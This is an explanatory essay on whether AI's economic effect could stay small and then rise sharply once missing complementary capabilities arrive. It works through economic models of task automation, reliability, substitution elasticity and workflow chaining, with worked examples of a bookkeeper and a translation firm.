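# Will AI's economic impact jump once all the complementary capabilities are in place?

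## What does it mean for AI's economic effect to arrive suddenly?

Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to change how people work over decades, as electricity and computers did. Others think AI may add little to the economy for years, because it lacks some of the abilities that most jobs require, and then add a great deal soon after it gains the last of them. If the latter are right, a small effect so far is only weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

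The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, notes that AI agents (programs that carry out long jobs by themselves) have improved exponentially while the broader economy "seems almost remarkably unchanged". Few people on either side dispute this, but they disagree about what to infer from it.

### The argument and its premises

In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, released a podcast episode in which two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, compared their forecasts. Erdil took AI's small economic effect as a sign that many capabilities were still missing. Barnett suggested that the systems might have done little "because you need all of [the capabilities] together before they're sort of explosive". In that case, he said, nobody could predict AI's later impact by extrapolating from its impact up to that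 point, and Erdil agreed.

They agreed on this but expected very different waits. Barnett thought growth above 5% a year was 10 to 15 years off, and Erdil thought it was about 35 years off. Erdil has since shortened at least one estimate. In 2025 he expected AI that could do any remote job to be about 30 years away, but *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040.

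Set out step by step, Barnett's argument runs as follows.

1. Most valuable work requires several capabilities at once.
2. Those capabilities are complements: each raises the value of the others, so lacking one lowers the return on all.
3. AI systems have some of these capabilities and lack others.
4. They may gain the missing ones within a short time.
5. Therefore AI's economic effect may stay small until late and then rise fast.

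The claims that work needs several capabilities and that these capabilities are complements are economic, and an economist could test them in a workplace without computers. The claim that AI has some of these capabilities and lacks others is an observation about present systems. Only the claim that the rest may come soon is a forecast about AI. Barnett and Erdil disagreed about this last claim because Erdil expected more capabilities to be missing than Barnett did.

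Erdil could therefore accept Barnett's warning about extrapolation without accepting a sudden rise in the near future. If capabilities are complements and AI lacks some of them, the ones it has can't yet produce their full value, so past impact understates what the full set would be worth. That argument requires no forecast. A late, fast rise depends on when the missing capabilities arrive and on whether people can cheaply supply what AI lacks, a condition the numbered steps leave out. Where people can, firms collect much of the gain early by pairing workers with machines, and the last capability adds only the remainder.

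How strictly the capabilities depend on one another also matters. If lacking any one makes the others worthless, the whole gain comes when the last one arrives, even if the earlier ones arrived over thirty years. If an incomplete set still has some value, each new capability adds part of the gain, and the total rises abruptly only when several arrive close together.

The podcast contains a milder version of the idea. Barnett thought that AI's value was limited mainly by models' inability to keep a coherent picture of a situation over long periods, and that solving this alone would unlock a great deal of value even if AI still lacked other abilities. Erdil guessed that it would bring in trillions of dollars a year in revenue, though both thought it would fall short of explosive growth. On this view, the last missing capability differs from one kind of work to another, so the economy could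 see separate jumps in different kinds of work instead of a single large one.

### A bookkeeper's month

A bookkeeper who closes the accounts of a small building firm each month collects the invoices and receipts, enters them in the ledger, checks the ledger against the bank statement, phones suppliers about anything that does not match, and writes a summary for the owner. Each of these is a *task*, a unit of work that the owner could assign to a person or a machine. Together they make up a *workflow*, a set of linked tasks that someone must finish before the firm gets anything of value. Even when every entry is in the ledger, the owner does not know how much money the firm has until someone checks the ledger against the bank statement.

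A *capability* is more general than a task. Remembering the firm's past dealings is a capability, and the bookkeeper uses it when choosing an account for a scaffolding bill, deciding whether a mismatch matters, and talking to a supplier the firm has promised to pay in instalments. One weak capability can therefore impair several tasks. Barnett similarly argued that very few American jobs consist of a single intervention in a process, and that most require background history that the worker picks up over time.

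Software that reads every invoice correctly but forgets the instalment plan will report the same false mismatch each month, and a person will have to clear it. Better memory would make the accurate reading worth more, so the two are *complements*. Complements can also lie outside the technology. Erdil's example was the light bulb, which was useless to households in 1870 because homes had no electricity. A bookkeeping system with every capability a person has would be in a similar position if the bank denied it access to the account.

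Under *partial automation*, software enters the invoices and matches them to the bank statement, while the bookkeeper makes the calls, writes the summary and checks the software's work. The firm saves hours, but it still has to find, pay and wait for a bookkeeper. Under *full automation*, machines do every task, and the owner could close the books every night for the cost of the computing. Automating the last few tasks removes the need to have a person on hand, so it can be worth more to the firm than the few hours of labour it saves.

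### How to measure a jump

The best-developed attempt to define "sudden" precisely is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of abrupt advances in past technologies by AI Impacts, a research group that works on forecasting AI. It measures a *discontinuity* by how many years of progress at the old rate a technology gained at once. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything over 100 years large.

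Whether a change counts as sudden depends heavily on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the nineteenth century, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the size of Royal Navy warships, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. Anyone who calls a future rise in output discontinuous will likewise have to defend their choice of trend.

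Quantities that start at zero need a further rule, because the first unit of anything counts as infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) deals with them separately for this reason. For example, the number of firms whose books close with no human involvement will at some point go from none to one, but that will mean little. The cost of a correct set of monthly accounts would be a better measure, because it had a long history before AI.

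By this measure, total output would have to grow very fast to count as a jump. In an economy that grows 2% a year, a year of 5% growth equals about two and a half years of ordinary progress, well short of even a moderate discontinuity. Output would have to rise by roughly 24% in a single year to end up ten years ahead of trend. So the 5% growth that Barnett and Erdil used as a milestone would not count as a jump, even though it would astonish most economists.

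### Jumps, faster growth and smooth acceleration

One kind of dramatic rise in output is a *jump in level*, in which output moves to a higher path and then grows at its old rate. Suppose AI gives an economy growing at 2% a year a one-time productivity gain of 20%, spread over four years. Growth rises to nearly 7% for those four years and then returns to 2%. Midway through, nobody could tell from growth figures alone whether the faster growth was temporary or permanent.

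A *lasting rise in the growth rate* may begin without a visible jump and matter far more in the end. For example, when AI Impacts treated land speed records as one linear trend, it found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. But soon after the first jet-propelled car, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year.

Change can also be *fast but continuous*, with growth rising slightly each year rather than jumping. If growth started at 2% and rose by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 9.5% in the fifteenth year. Output would be about 2.4 times its starting level, compared with 1.35 times under steady 2% growth. People living through this might well call it sudden, even though it would not register on AI Impacts' measure.

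A useful way to check claims about sudden growth is to look at the size of the economy they imply. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate. They calculate that an economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6% a year. Many people who would accept a forecast of "15% growth" would hesitate to predict a tenfold increase.

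### Four things that may or may not jump together

People often use "impact" for four different things: what AI can do, how much firms use it, how many people firms employ, and how much the economy produces. A jump in one may not cause a jump in the next. The clearest historical case in AI Impacts' collection is the atomic bomb, which delivered about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy released per weight of explosive but no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though the cost evidence is weak. Across the collection, 13 of 16 trends in single product features, such as ship size, contained a discontinuity, compared with two of six trends closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day. The samples are small, and AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

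How firms are organised affects how they use AI's abilities. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds a theoretical model that separates competence, meaning skill at things like coding and writing, from coordination, meaning how well workers or AI agents function together. In the model's simplest version, greater competence raises output per worker but doesn't change the most productive size of firm, while better coordination allows firms to grow. AI could therefore become far more competent without transforming the economy much, until coordination passes a threshold and large firms staffed mainly by AI take over the market. Imas and colleagues stress that such scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

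Use of AI can also jump while its abilities improve only gradually. A building firm will keep its bookkeeper for as long as the bookkeeper is cheaper than software plus the cost of the software's mistakes. Steady improvement can eventually make the software the cheaper option without any breakthrough. The pace of adoption also depends on whether one counts firms or the people they employ. Lashkari, Li and colleagues, in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, model computer vision, where preparing a system for each new task has a fixed cost that large firms can spread over more work. They project that automation will reach 23% of American firms by 2035, and that those firms will account for 60% of employment.

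In Imas and colleagues' model, employment changes gradually when AI displaces people within firms that use both, but suddenly when AI-run firms drive human-run firms out of business. Imas expects the effect to show up in wages before employment. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he allows that a future discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself, could make later effects very different from past ones.

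Total output is the hardest of the four to move. If bookkeeping accounted for 1% of an economy's costs and became free overnight, the change would be catastrophic for bookkeepers, but output would rise by only about 1%, or half a year of normal growth. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, partly because consumers may keep spending heavily on things that AI cannot fully produce. Barnett was optimistic about capabilities, but even assuming a system as good as humans at everything and cheap enough to run widely, he was only 70 to 80% sure that annual growth would exceed 30%.

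## How can steady progress have a small effect first and a large one later?

Better AI raises national output only through several intermediate stages. New capabilities let AI do more tasks, more reliable work on each task yields more finished products, and workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to other work. At every stage, the gains can start small and grow later, even if AI improves at a constant pace. The numbers in the worked examples below are hypothetical unless they come from a named work.

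### From capabilities to tasks

Suppose all work draws on ten capabilities, each task requires five of them, and every combination of five is equally common. There are 252 such combinations. An AI system with seven of the capabilities has everything required for 21 of those combinations, so it can do 8% of tasks. With eight capabilities it can do 22%, with nine it can do 50%, and with ten it can do them all.

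When the tenth capability arrives, the system becomes able to do the half of all tasks that require it, because it can already meet their other requirements. The tenth need not be harder or more important than the others, since each capability is required by half of all tasks. The first added nothing when it arrived because no task required it alone.

The size of the final step depends on how many capabilities a typical task needs. If each task required only two of the ten, the last capability would let the system do another 20% of tasks, and if each required nine, it would add 90%. If equal numbers of tasks required one capability, two, and so on up to ten, a system with five capabilities could do about 8% of tasks and one with nine could do 45%. The gains would begin earlier, but the last capability would still add more than half of all tasks.

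*The Network Structure of Economic Output* (Hausmann and Hidalgo, 2011) applied the same reasoning to countries. It noted that Cameroon, Chile and the Netherlands had similar populations in 2000 but exported 91, 487 and 745 of 772 types of product. In its model, a country can make a product only if it has every capability the product requires. If each product requires each capability with probability q, a country with k of the N existing capabilities can make a share of roughly (qk/N + 1 − q)^N of all products.

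Hausmann and Hidalgo describe a world where the average product needs 30 of 50 capabilities. A country with five would gain nothing from one or two more, and probably nothing from ten more. By their formula, a country with 40 could make about 0.2% of products, one with 45 about 5%, and one with 49 about 55%. They call the early stretch, where the curve of products against capabilities is flat, a "quiescence trap". They also prove that this curve always bends upwards, as long as the capabilities a country has are unrelated to the ones that products require.

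Their evidence is about trade, and they infer the capabilities from export patterns rather than observing them directly. The model reproduces several of those patterns, but it matches the wide differences between countries only if countries differ greatly in how many capabilities they have. The model therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't estimate how many capabilities AI lacks.

The proviso about unrelated capabilities matters more for AI than for countries, because AI companies choose what to work on and have good reason to start with the abilities that most customers need. If the last capability they develop is one that only a tenth of tasks require, it can let AI do at most another tenth of tasks. But a capability may also come last because it is hard to build. Keeping track of a long project, which Barnett considered the main obstacle, is hard for AI and useful in a great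 many jobs.

A country can also get around a missing capability by trading. Hausmann and Hidalgo observe that making shirts once required a country to master design, cloth buying, cutting, sewing, branding and distribution, but many countries can now start by cutting and sewing to order. People can similarly supply the capabilities that AI lacks.

### From separate steps to a finished product

Having every capability isn't enough if the work is unreliable. The standard economic treatment of this problem is Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. It considers products that require many tasks, where a mistake in any one can ruin the whole product.

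Kremer measures a worker's skill at a task by q, the share of the product's full value that one can expect to remain after the worker has done it. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. If a product has n tasks, then expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is the amount of capital, α determines how much capital matters, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The important feature is that the q's multiply.

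If making a product takes ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. At 99% each, all ten succeed 90% of the time. Raising each step's success rate by a tenth multiplies the number of good products by about 2.6.

Now suppose that nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 50%. The whole process works 46% of the time, and raising the weak step to 99% increases this to 90%. If the other nine steps each worked only 70% of the time, the same improvement would raise overall success from 2% to 4%. The steps are complements because improving one helps more when the others are reliable.

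Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. The second assumption is often too strict for software, which can easily try again. Retrying only helps if a person or program can detect the failures. If they detect every failure and the software gets a second attempt, a step that works 90% of the time becomes one that works 99% of the time, and the ten-step process succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%, without any improvement in the underlying model.

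The more steps a job has, the more small differences in reliability matter. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake spoils the job, an AI system can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For a success rate of one half, that is between six and seven steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The first improvement added nine percentage points and the second less than one, but each made the feasible job about ten times longer.

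The same progress can therefore look slow or fast depending on what is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at fixed intervals and wants it to be right more often, but the success rate can't exceed 100%. The other wants AI to handle the longest possible job at a tolerable error rate, and that length has no upper limit.

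*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that each additional "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes roughly equal engineering effort. The table below applies this to a 100-step workflow. The last column shows how often a person must check the results for each unchecked stretch to have at least a 90% chance of having no errors, based on a rule from the same paper.

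| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed | Human checks per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 100 |
| 99% | 37% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 0.1 |

A firm that wants to run the workflow unattended gets almost nothing at 90% reliability and most of the benefit as reliability rises to 99% and then 99.9%. If the firm keeps a person to check the work, it saves nine-tenths of the checking as soon as reliability reaches 99%. Equal effort at each step therefore produces a gain that looks sudden where machines work alone but comes much earlier where people work alongside them. The person is still needed after that early saving, and at any given level of reliability the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the job.

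Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort, that effort may be large. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one widely used scaling law, halving the error rate through more training compute alone would take roughly 90 times as much compute.

Real systems don't follow the simple formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list that matched words to numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. In the first experiment, the models answered without reasoning first. Most were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model got the total right less than half the time. Accuracy at each step fell over time, partly because earlier mistakes in the record made further mistakes more likely. Past errors did not have this effect on the 2025 models that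 reasoned before answering. The weaker models could finish only much shorter jobs than their accuracy on a single step suggested.

### From tasks to output

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 equally costly tasks, with one worker on each task. Every unit of output requires all 100 tasks in fixed proportion. If AI takes over ten tasks at no cost, the ten workers who did them can spread out over the remaining 90. Each of those tasks now has 1.11 workers, so output rises to 1.11 times its old level.

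If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, output is 1/(1 − s) times what it was. It doubles when s reaches 50% and is ten times the original at 90%. Automating one more percentage point of tasks adds about 1% of the original output when s is 10%, 4% when s is 50%, and 111% when s is 90%. Automating the last tasks adds more because each one employs many more workers by then, and all of them move to the few tasks that remain.

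Fixed proportions are an extreme case. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how far buyers or firms shift between two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other. If σ is 0, the proportions are fixed. When σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper ends up with a smaller share of total spending, because the extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price.

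The general formula follows from the production function in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, if one assumes equally important tasks and a single kind of worker:

1. Let output be Y = [∫ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)), where yᵢ is the amount of task i and the integral runs over all tasks. With one worker per task, every yᵢ equals 1, and so does Y.
2. AI makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero.
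3. The workers spread over the remaining tasks, so each has 1/(1 − s) workers. Output is now [(1 − s) × (1/(1 − s))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).
4. This simplifies to (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − s), which equals (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

In the last step, the first factor is the gain from having unlimited amounts of whatever AI produces, and the second is the gain from moving workers. If no workers move, only the first factor remains.

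| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0, workers stay | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 2.68 | 26.8 |

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and workers can't move between them, AI could perform 99 of the 100 tasks for free without changing output. The one worker on the hundredth task would still do only enough for the original amount of output, so the entire gain would arrive when AI took over that task. This is the purest form of Barnett's argument, and it requires both of these strict conditions. Relaxing either one spreads out the gain, although some of it will still come late if workers need years to retrain.

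Jones and Tonetti use the version in which nobody moves to show how little an enormous advance in one area might raise GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and if σ were 0.5, making everything software does infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2%. If σ were 0.3, doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by nearly a fifth.

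Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because of past estimates of how easily firms substitute between capital and labour, which they regard as an upper limit on σ between tasks. One review they cite finds an average of 0.3, and two other studies find between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power became far more abundant, as one would expect if σ is below 1. All this evidence comes from earlier machines, so it is a better guide to AI that does part of the work than to AI that could do nearly everything.

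### A steep curve without a break

Feeding the ten-capability example into the formula for fixed proportions, with workers free to move, gives the following results.

| Capabilities in place | Share of tasks AI can do | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1.02 |
| 7 | 8% | 1.09 |
| 8 | 22% | 1.29 |
| 9 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 100% | unlimited |

Extrapolating from the first seven capabilities would badly underestimate the effect of the last three. The final row looks like a jump only because the example takes the tenth capability from absent to complete in one step. If it first worked for half of the tasks that need it, AI could do 75% of all tasks and output would be four times its original level. If it worked for nine-tenths of them, AI could do 95% of all tasks and output would be 20 times the original level. Output would rise over however long the capability took to mature.

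If the share of tasks automated by AI rose by two percentage points every year, output would grow by 2.3% in the year the share went from 10% to 12%, by 4.2% in the year it went from 50% to 52%, and by 25% in the year it went from 90% to 92%. Growth would already have been 20% the year before that, so the 25% would be a small step up, even though it is far above the 2% that people are used to. Complementarity by itself therefore makes growth accelerate late. A jump needs something more, such as a capability that arrives all at once or, as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proposes, firms reorganising abruptly in response to smooth improvements.

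Whether growth accelerates depends on what "steady progress" means. In one scenario in Aghion, Jones and Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. In the fixed-proportions example, automating 2% of the remaining tasks a year would raise output by about 2% a year indefinitely. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business has automated its remaining tasks at roughly this pace since 1950, with little change over time, though they got the estimate by asking a language model to classify tasks decade by decade. For growth to accelerate, AI would have to take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as it does in the ten-capability example.

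Jones and Tonetti give another reason to expect a smooth curve. If machines improve gradually, a firm replaces a worker with one when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings grow afterwards as the machine gets cheaper or better, while the worker would not have. The switch can save a lot immediately if something other than cost has held the machine back. For example, if bookkeeping software is already far cheaper than a bookkeeper but the bank won't give it access to the account, the firm will make a large saving on the day the bank grants access.

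A few tasks that are hard to automate would also limit how far output could rise. Jones and Tonetti suggest several that may need people for decades, including looking after a patient with dementia overnight and running a kindergarten class. If such tasks made up 5% of the original costs and every task was still needed in fixed proportion, output could never exceed 20 times its starting level. Charles Jones (2026) makes a similar weak-link argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and therefore expects growth to accelerate only slowly.

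### What the formulas leave out

AI's work costs money, which the formulas leave out. If AI did each task for a tenth of what a worker costs, automating half of all tasks would multiply output by 1.8 instead of 2, and automating 90% would multiply it by 5.3 instead of 10. Full automation would multiply it by only ten. Costs therefore matter much more near full automation, where the simple formula predicts the largest gains, than they do early on.

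Benjamin Jones (2025) assumes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that a laboratory will automate a task only where a machine is cheaper than a worker. Aghion and colleagues add that automating more tasks spreads a fixed stock of machines more thinly. In their model, automation raises output only if each automated task receives more capital than each remaining task receives labour.

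Workers freed by automation need physical inputs too. An accountant who becomes a bricklayer can't build anything without bricks, land and cement. If construction needs those inputs in fixed proportions and their supply can't grow, its output won't grow either, however many accountants change jobs.

Demand can also fall short. A post on Imas's blog, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a hypothetical firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day but customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm needs only one worker. The other nine add to the economy's output only if they find something else to produce that people want to buy. The 1/(1 − s) formula assumes that all nine do so immediately.

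Finally, the list of tasks can change. Nobody repaired computers or typed data into spreadsheets a century ago. Aghion and colleagues, crediting the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, discuss the possibility that people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. The share of tasks that are automated could then stay constant, and so could the growth rate. Jones and Tonetti instead treat most new work as new ways of doing old tasks. They count tilling a field by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor as the same task. They do this partly because adding a new task could reduce output when every task is essential.

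## Why might a firm automate a whole workflow at once?

Some choices about how to use AI are all-or-nothing, such as whether anyone reads its work before it goes to the customer. Several recent economic models show how a firm facing such choices can change in steps while AI improves smoothly, though the cause differs between models.

### Three ways to translate a book

The software engineer Andre Infante, in *When will AI transform the economy*, imagines a firm that translates non-fiction books of 5,000 sentences. A human translator takes 300 hours at $60 an hour, which comes to $18,000 a book, and makes essentially no errors. A machine can translate the book for almost nothing, and a person can then review and correct it in 100 hours for $6,000. The firm can also publish the machine's translation unread, but each wrong sentence then costs it $50 in lost future business, a figure Infante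 admits is arbitrary.

Suppose that repairing a sentence costs as much as translating it from scratch, which is $3.60. If the machine gets a share e of the sentences wrong, a book costs

- $18,000 by hand,
- $6,000 + $18,000 × e with a machine and a reviewer, and
- $250,000 × e with the machine alone.

| Sentences the machine gets right | By hand | Machine and reviewer | Machine alone | Paid hours with the cheapest method |
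|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18,000 | $18,600 | $175,000 | 300 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |
| 99.9% | $18,000 | $6,018 | $250 | 0 |

Below 33% accuracy, correcting the machine's work takes longer than starting from scratch. Between 33% and 97.4%, the firm does best with a machine and a reviewer, and each extra percentage point of accuracy saves three hours of work. Above 97.4%, the firm does best with the machine alone, so paid human work drops from 108 hours a book, or about $6,500, to zero.

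The firm's total cost stays the same when it makes this switch. A machine with 97.4% accuracy gets about 129 sentences wrong. With a reviewer, the firm pays $6,000 for the reading and about $465 for the corrections, or about $6,465 in total. Without one, it pays no wages but loses about the same amount in future business.

### Why paid work can jump when cost does not

The firm switches when the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing, as in Jones and Tonetti's argument about machines that improve gradually. The cost of each method is a continuous function of accuracy, so the lowest of those costs is too.

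That reasoning applies only to the firm's total cost. The firm doesn't care whether that cost consists of wages or lost sales, so wages can disappear all at once if another cost of the same size replaces them.

The switch does make costs fall faster as accuracy improves. An extra percentage point of accuracy saves $180 a book just before the switch and $2,500 just after it. The translators therefore lose their work before the firm gets most of the benefit. Readers are also worse off at first, because their books go from having no errors to having 129 bad sentences. The firm's accounts might still show a sudden gain, because it stops paying wages immediately but loses disappointed customers over the following months or years.

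Switching may also cost money, for example in severance pay or new software. A firm facing such costs will wait until the new method is clearly cheaper to run, so its running costs will drop on the day it switches, but those savings only repay what it spent on switching.

If errors cost more, the firm switches later, but the amount of work it cuts hardly changes. If each published error cost $500 instead of $50, the firm would keep its reviewers until accuracy reached about 99.8%, and then cut roughly $6,000 of paid work per book. The amount hardly changes because the work cut is essentially the reading, and a reviewer has to read the whole book even when it contains very few mistakes.

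The sudden switch also depends on every sentence being equally risky. Reading a sentence costs $1.20, and catching an error saves $46.40 after paying for the repair, so a sentence is worth reading if it has more than about a 2.6% chance of being wrong. If all sentences carry the same risk, the firm stops reading all of them when accuracy passes about 97.4%. If the risk instead varied evenly from zero to twice the average, and the firm knew which sentences were risky, it would read 87% of them at 90% average accuracy, half at 97.4%, and none above 98.7%. Infante acknowledges that varied difficulty would smooth the model's sharp transitions.

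Employment before the switch may not show that job losses are coming. Just before the switch, a book takes 108 hours of work, compared with 300 by hand, and costs about a third as much. If the lower price led publishers to order three times as many translations, the firm would employ slightly more translators than it did before it had the machine. After the switch it would employ none, no matter how many books it sold.

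Infante assumes that the machine costs almost nothing, which is reasonable for a firm that buys a finished translation service but less so for one that has to develop its own system. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) includes the cost of developing a model for each task and concludes that firms usually do better to assist people than to replace them. Some firms may therefore keep a reviewer alongside the machine indefinitely.

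### Checking only the end of a chain

The translation firm has only one task to automate, but most jobs have several that depend on one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a paper by five researchers at MIT, Yale and Microsoft, models a job as a sequence of steps. One of its examples is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings.

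The data scientist could ask an AI system to draft the report and then check the draft themselves, or they could have it build the analysis as well and check only the finished report. The researchers call a run of AI steps with a single check at the end an *AI chain*. Extending a chain saves the time a person would have spent doing or checking the intermediate steps. But a longer chain is more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed, and after each failure the person has to ask and check again. If one request and check takes t hours, a chain whose steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ takes an average of t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) hours of the person's time.

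Suppose finding the data takes a person half an hour, analyzing it takes three hours and writing the report takes four. Requesting a report from AI and checking it takes two hours, no matter how much of the earlier work AI did. Checking the data or the analysis separately takes as long as doing that step by hand, and AI is equally reliable at all three steps. The person still defines the question and presents the findings.

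| AI's reliability at each step | Fastest arrangement | Person's hours on the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | The person does everything | 7.5 |
| 50% to 55% | AI drafts the report | 7.5 falling to 7.1 |
| 55% to 85% | AI builds the analysis and drafts the report | 7.1 falling to 3.3 |
| Above 85% | AI finds the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report | 3.3 falling to 2 |

The best arrangement changes abruptly at each threshold, but the total hours of work don't jump. At 85% reliability, the switch saves half an hour of searching for data and adds half an hour of requests and checks. The person's time is the only cost in this version of the model, so no other cost can replace it, as lost sales did for the translation firm. Employment drops suddenly only if the firm switches methods and the switch raises some cost other than labour.

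The gains can still come late. In a two-step example in the paper, the best arrangement takes 14 units of a worker's time until AI quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The time falls to about 10.3 units as quality rises to 0.92, then to 4 as quality reaches 1. The researchers compare this pattern to the productivity J-curve, in which productivity stagnates or dips while firms reorganise and then rises. In their model, productivity stagnates and rises late but doesn't dip, because firms reorganise instantly and at no cost.

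Chains can also include steps that AI does badly. In another of the paper's examples, a person can do the middle of three steps in 6 units of time. AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time, so using AI for that step alone would take nearly 12 units. The step before it takes a person 25 units, and AI almost always gets it right, but checking it separately would take as long as doing it. Letting AI run through all three steps takes 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if each step went to whichever was faster at it alone, the person or AI. The firm would therefore automate the middle step, even though that step would not appear on a list of tasks at which AI beats people.

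The order of the steps matters for the same reason. The researchers describe a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI, because checking AI's work on each step separately takes longer than doing the step by hand. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, one check covers both, and the firm gives both to AI.

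All of this assumes that the final check catches every mistake. The researchers note that their argument still holds if longer chains take somewhat longer to check. Missed errors are a bigger problem, because someone reading a well-written report may not notice that AI used the wrong year's sales figures. The more steps the reader hasn't seen, the more such errors could reach the customer. Firms worried about this would wait for more reliable AI before extending their chains.

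Over a longer period, firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. In the paper's long-run model, a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, even those used for only a few minutes a day. Narrower jobs therefore cost less per hour, but handing work from one person to another takes time. In one example with three tasks, the cheapest arrangement is two jobs that together take 5.5 units of time and cost 18. The firm combines two of the tasks into one job because a hand-off between them would take 3 units. If AI cut that time to just over 2.8 units, perhaps by summarising the work for the next person, three narrower jobs would be cheapest.

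When the firm switched, its cost would still be 18, but the total time would jump from 5.5 units to 8.3. More people would work more hours at a lower average wage, so a sudden change in employment can be an increase. The researchers don't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower in general.

### Signs of chains in how people use AI

The same five researchers looked for signs of chains in two descriptions of American work. One was a government database that lists the tasks in each of 872 occupations. It doesn't give the tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model arrange them. The other was a set of 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in sequence. The researchers used Anthropic's analysis of millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to find out which tasks people already use AI for.

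The researchers found that AI tasks sat next to one another more often than in their random shuffles of the tasks. The average unbroken run was 1.45 AI tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are only slightly above one, so most AI tasks still stood alone.

The researchers also compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that people were about four to six percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task immediately before or after. That is a substantial difference, given that people used AI for only about 13% of the tasks in the database. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for the type of work.

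The evidence that scattered steps discourage the use of AI is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used it less when those steps were more scattered. The effect was moderate, with an increase of one standard deviation in scatter going with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in use. The researchers found no clear effect among occupations. They point out that practitioners recorded the order of steps in the business processes, while the order for occupations was a language model's guess, which may explain the different results. But the data on business processes are also imperfect. The researchers had to match each step to the most similar task in the government database, and only 4% of the steps were counted as done by AI.

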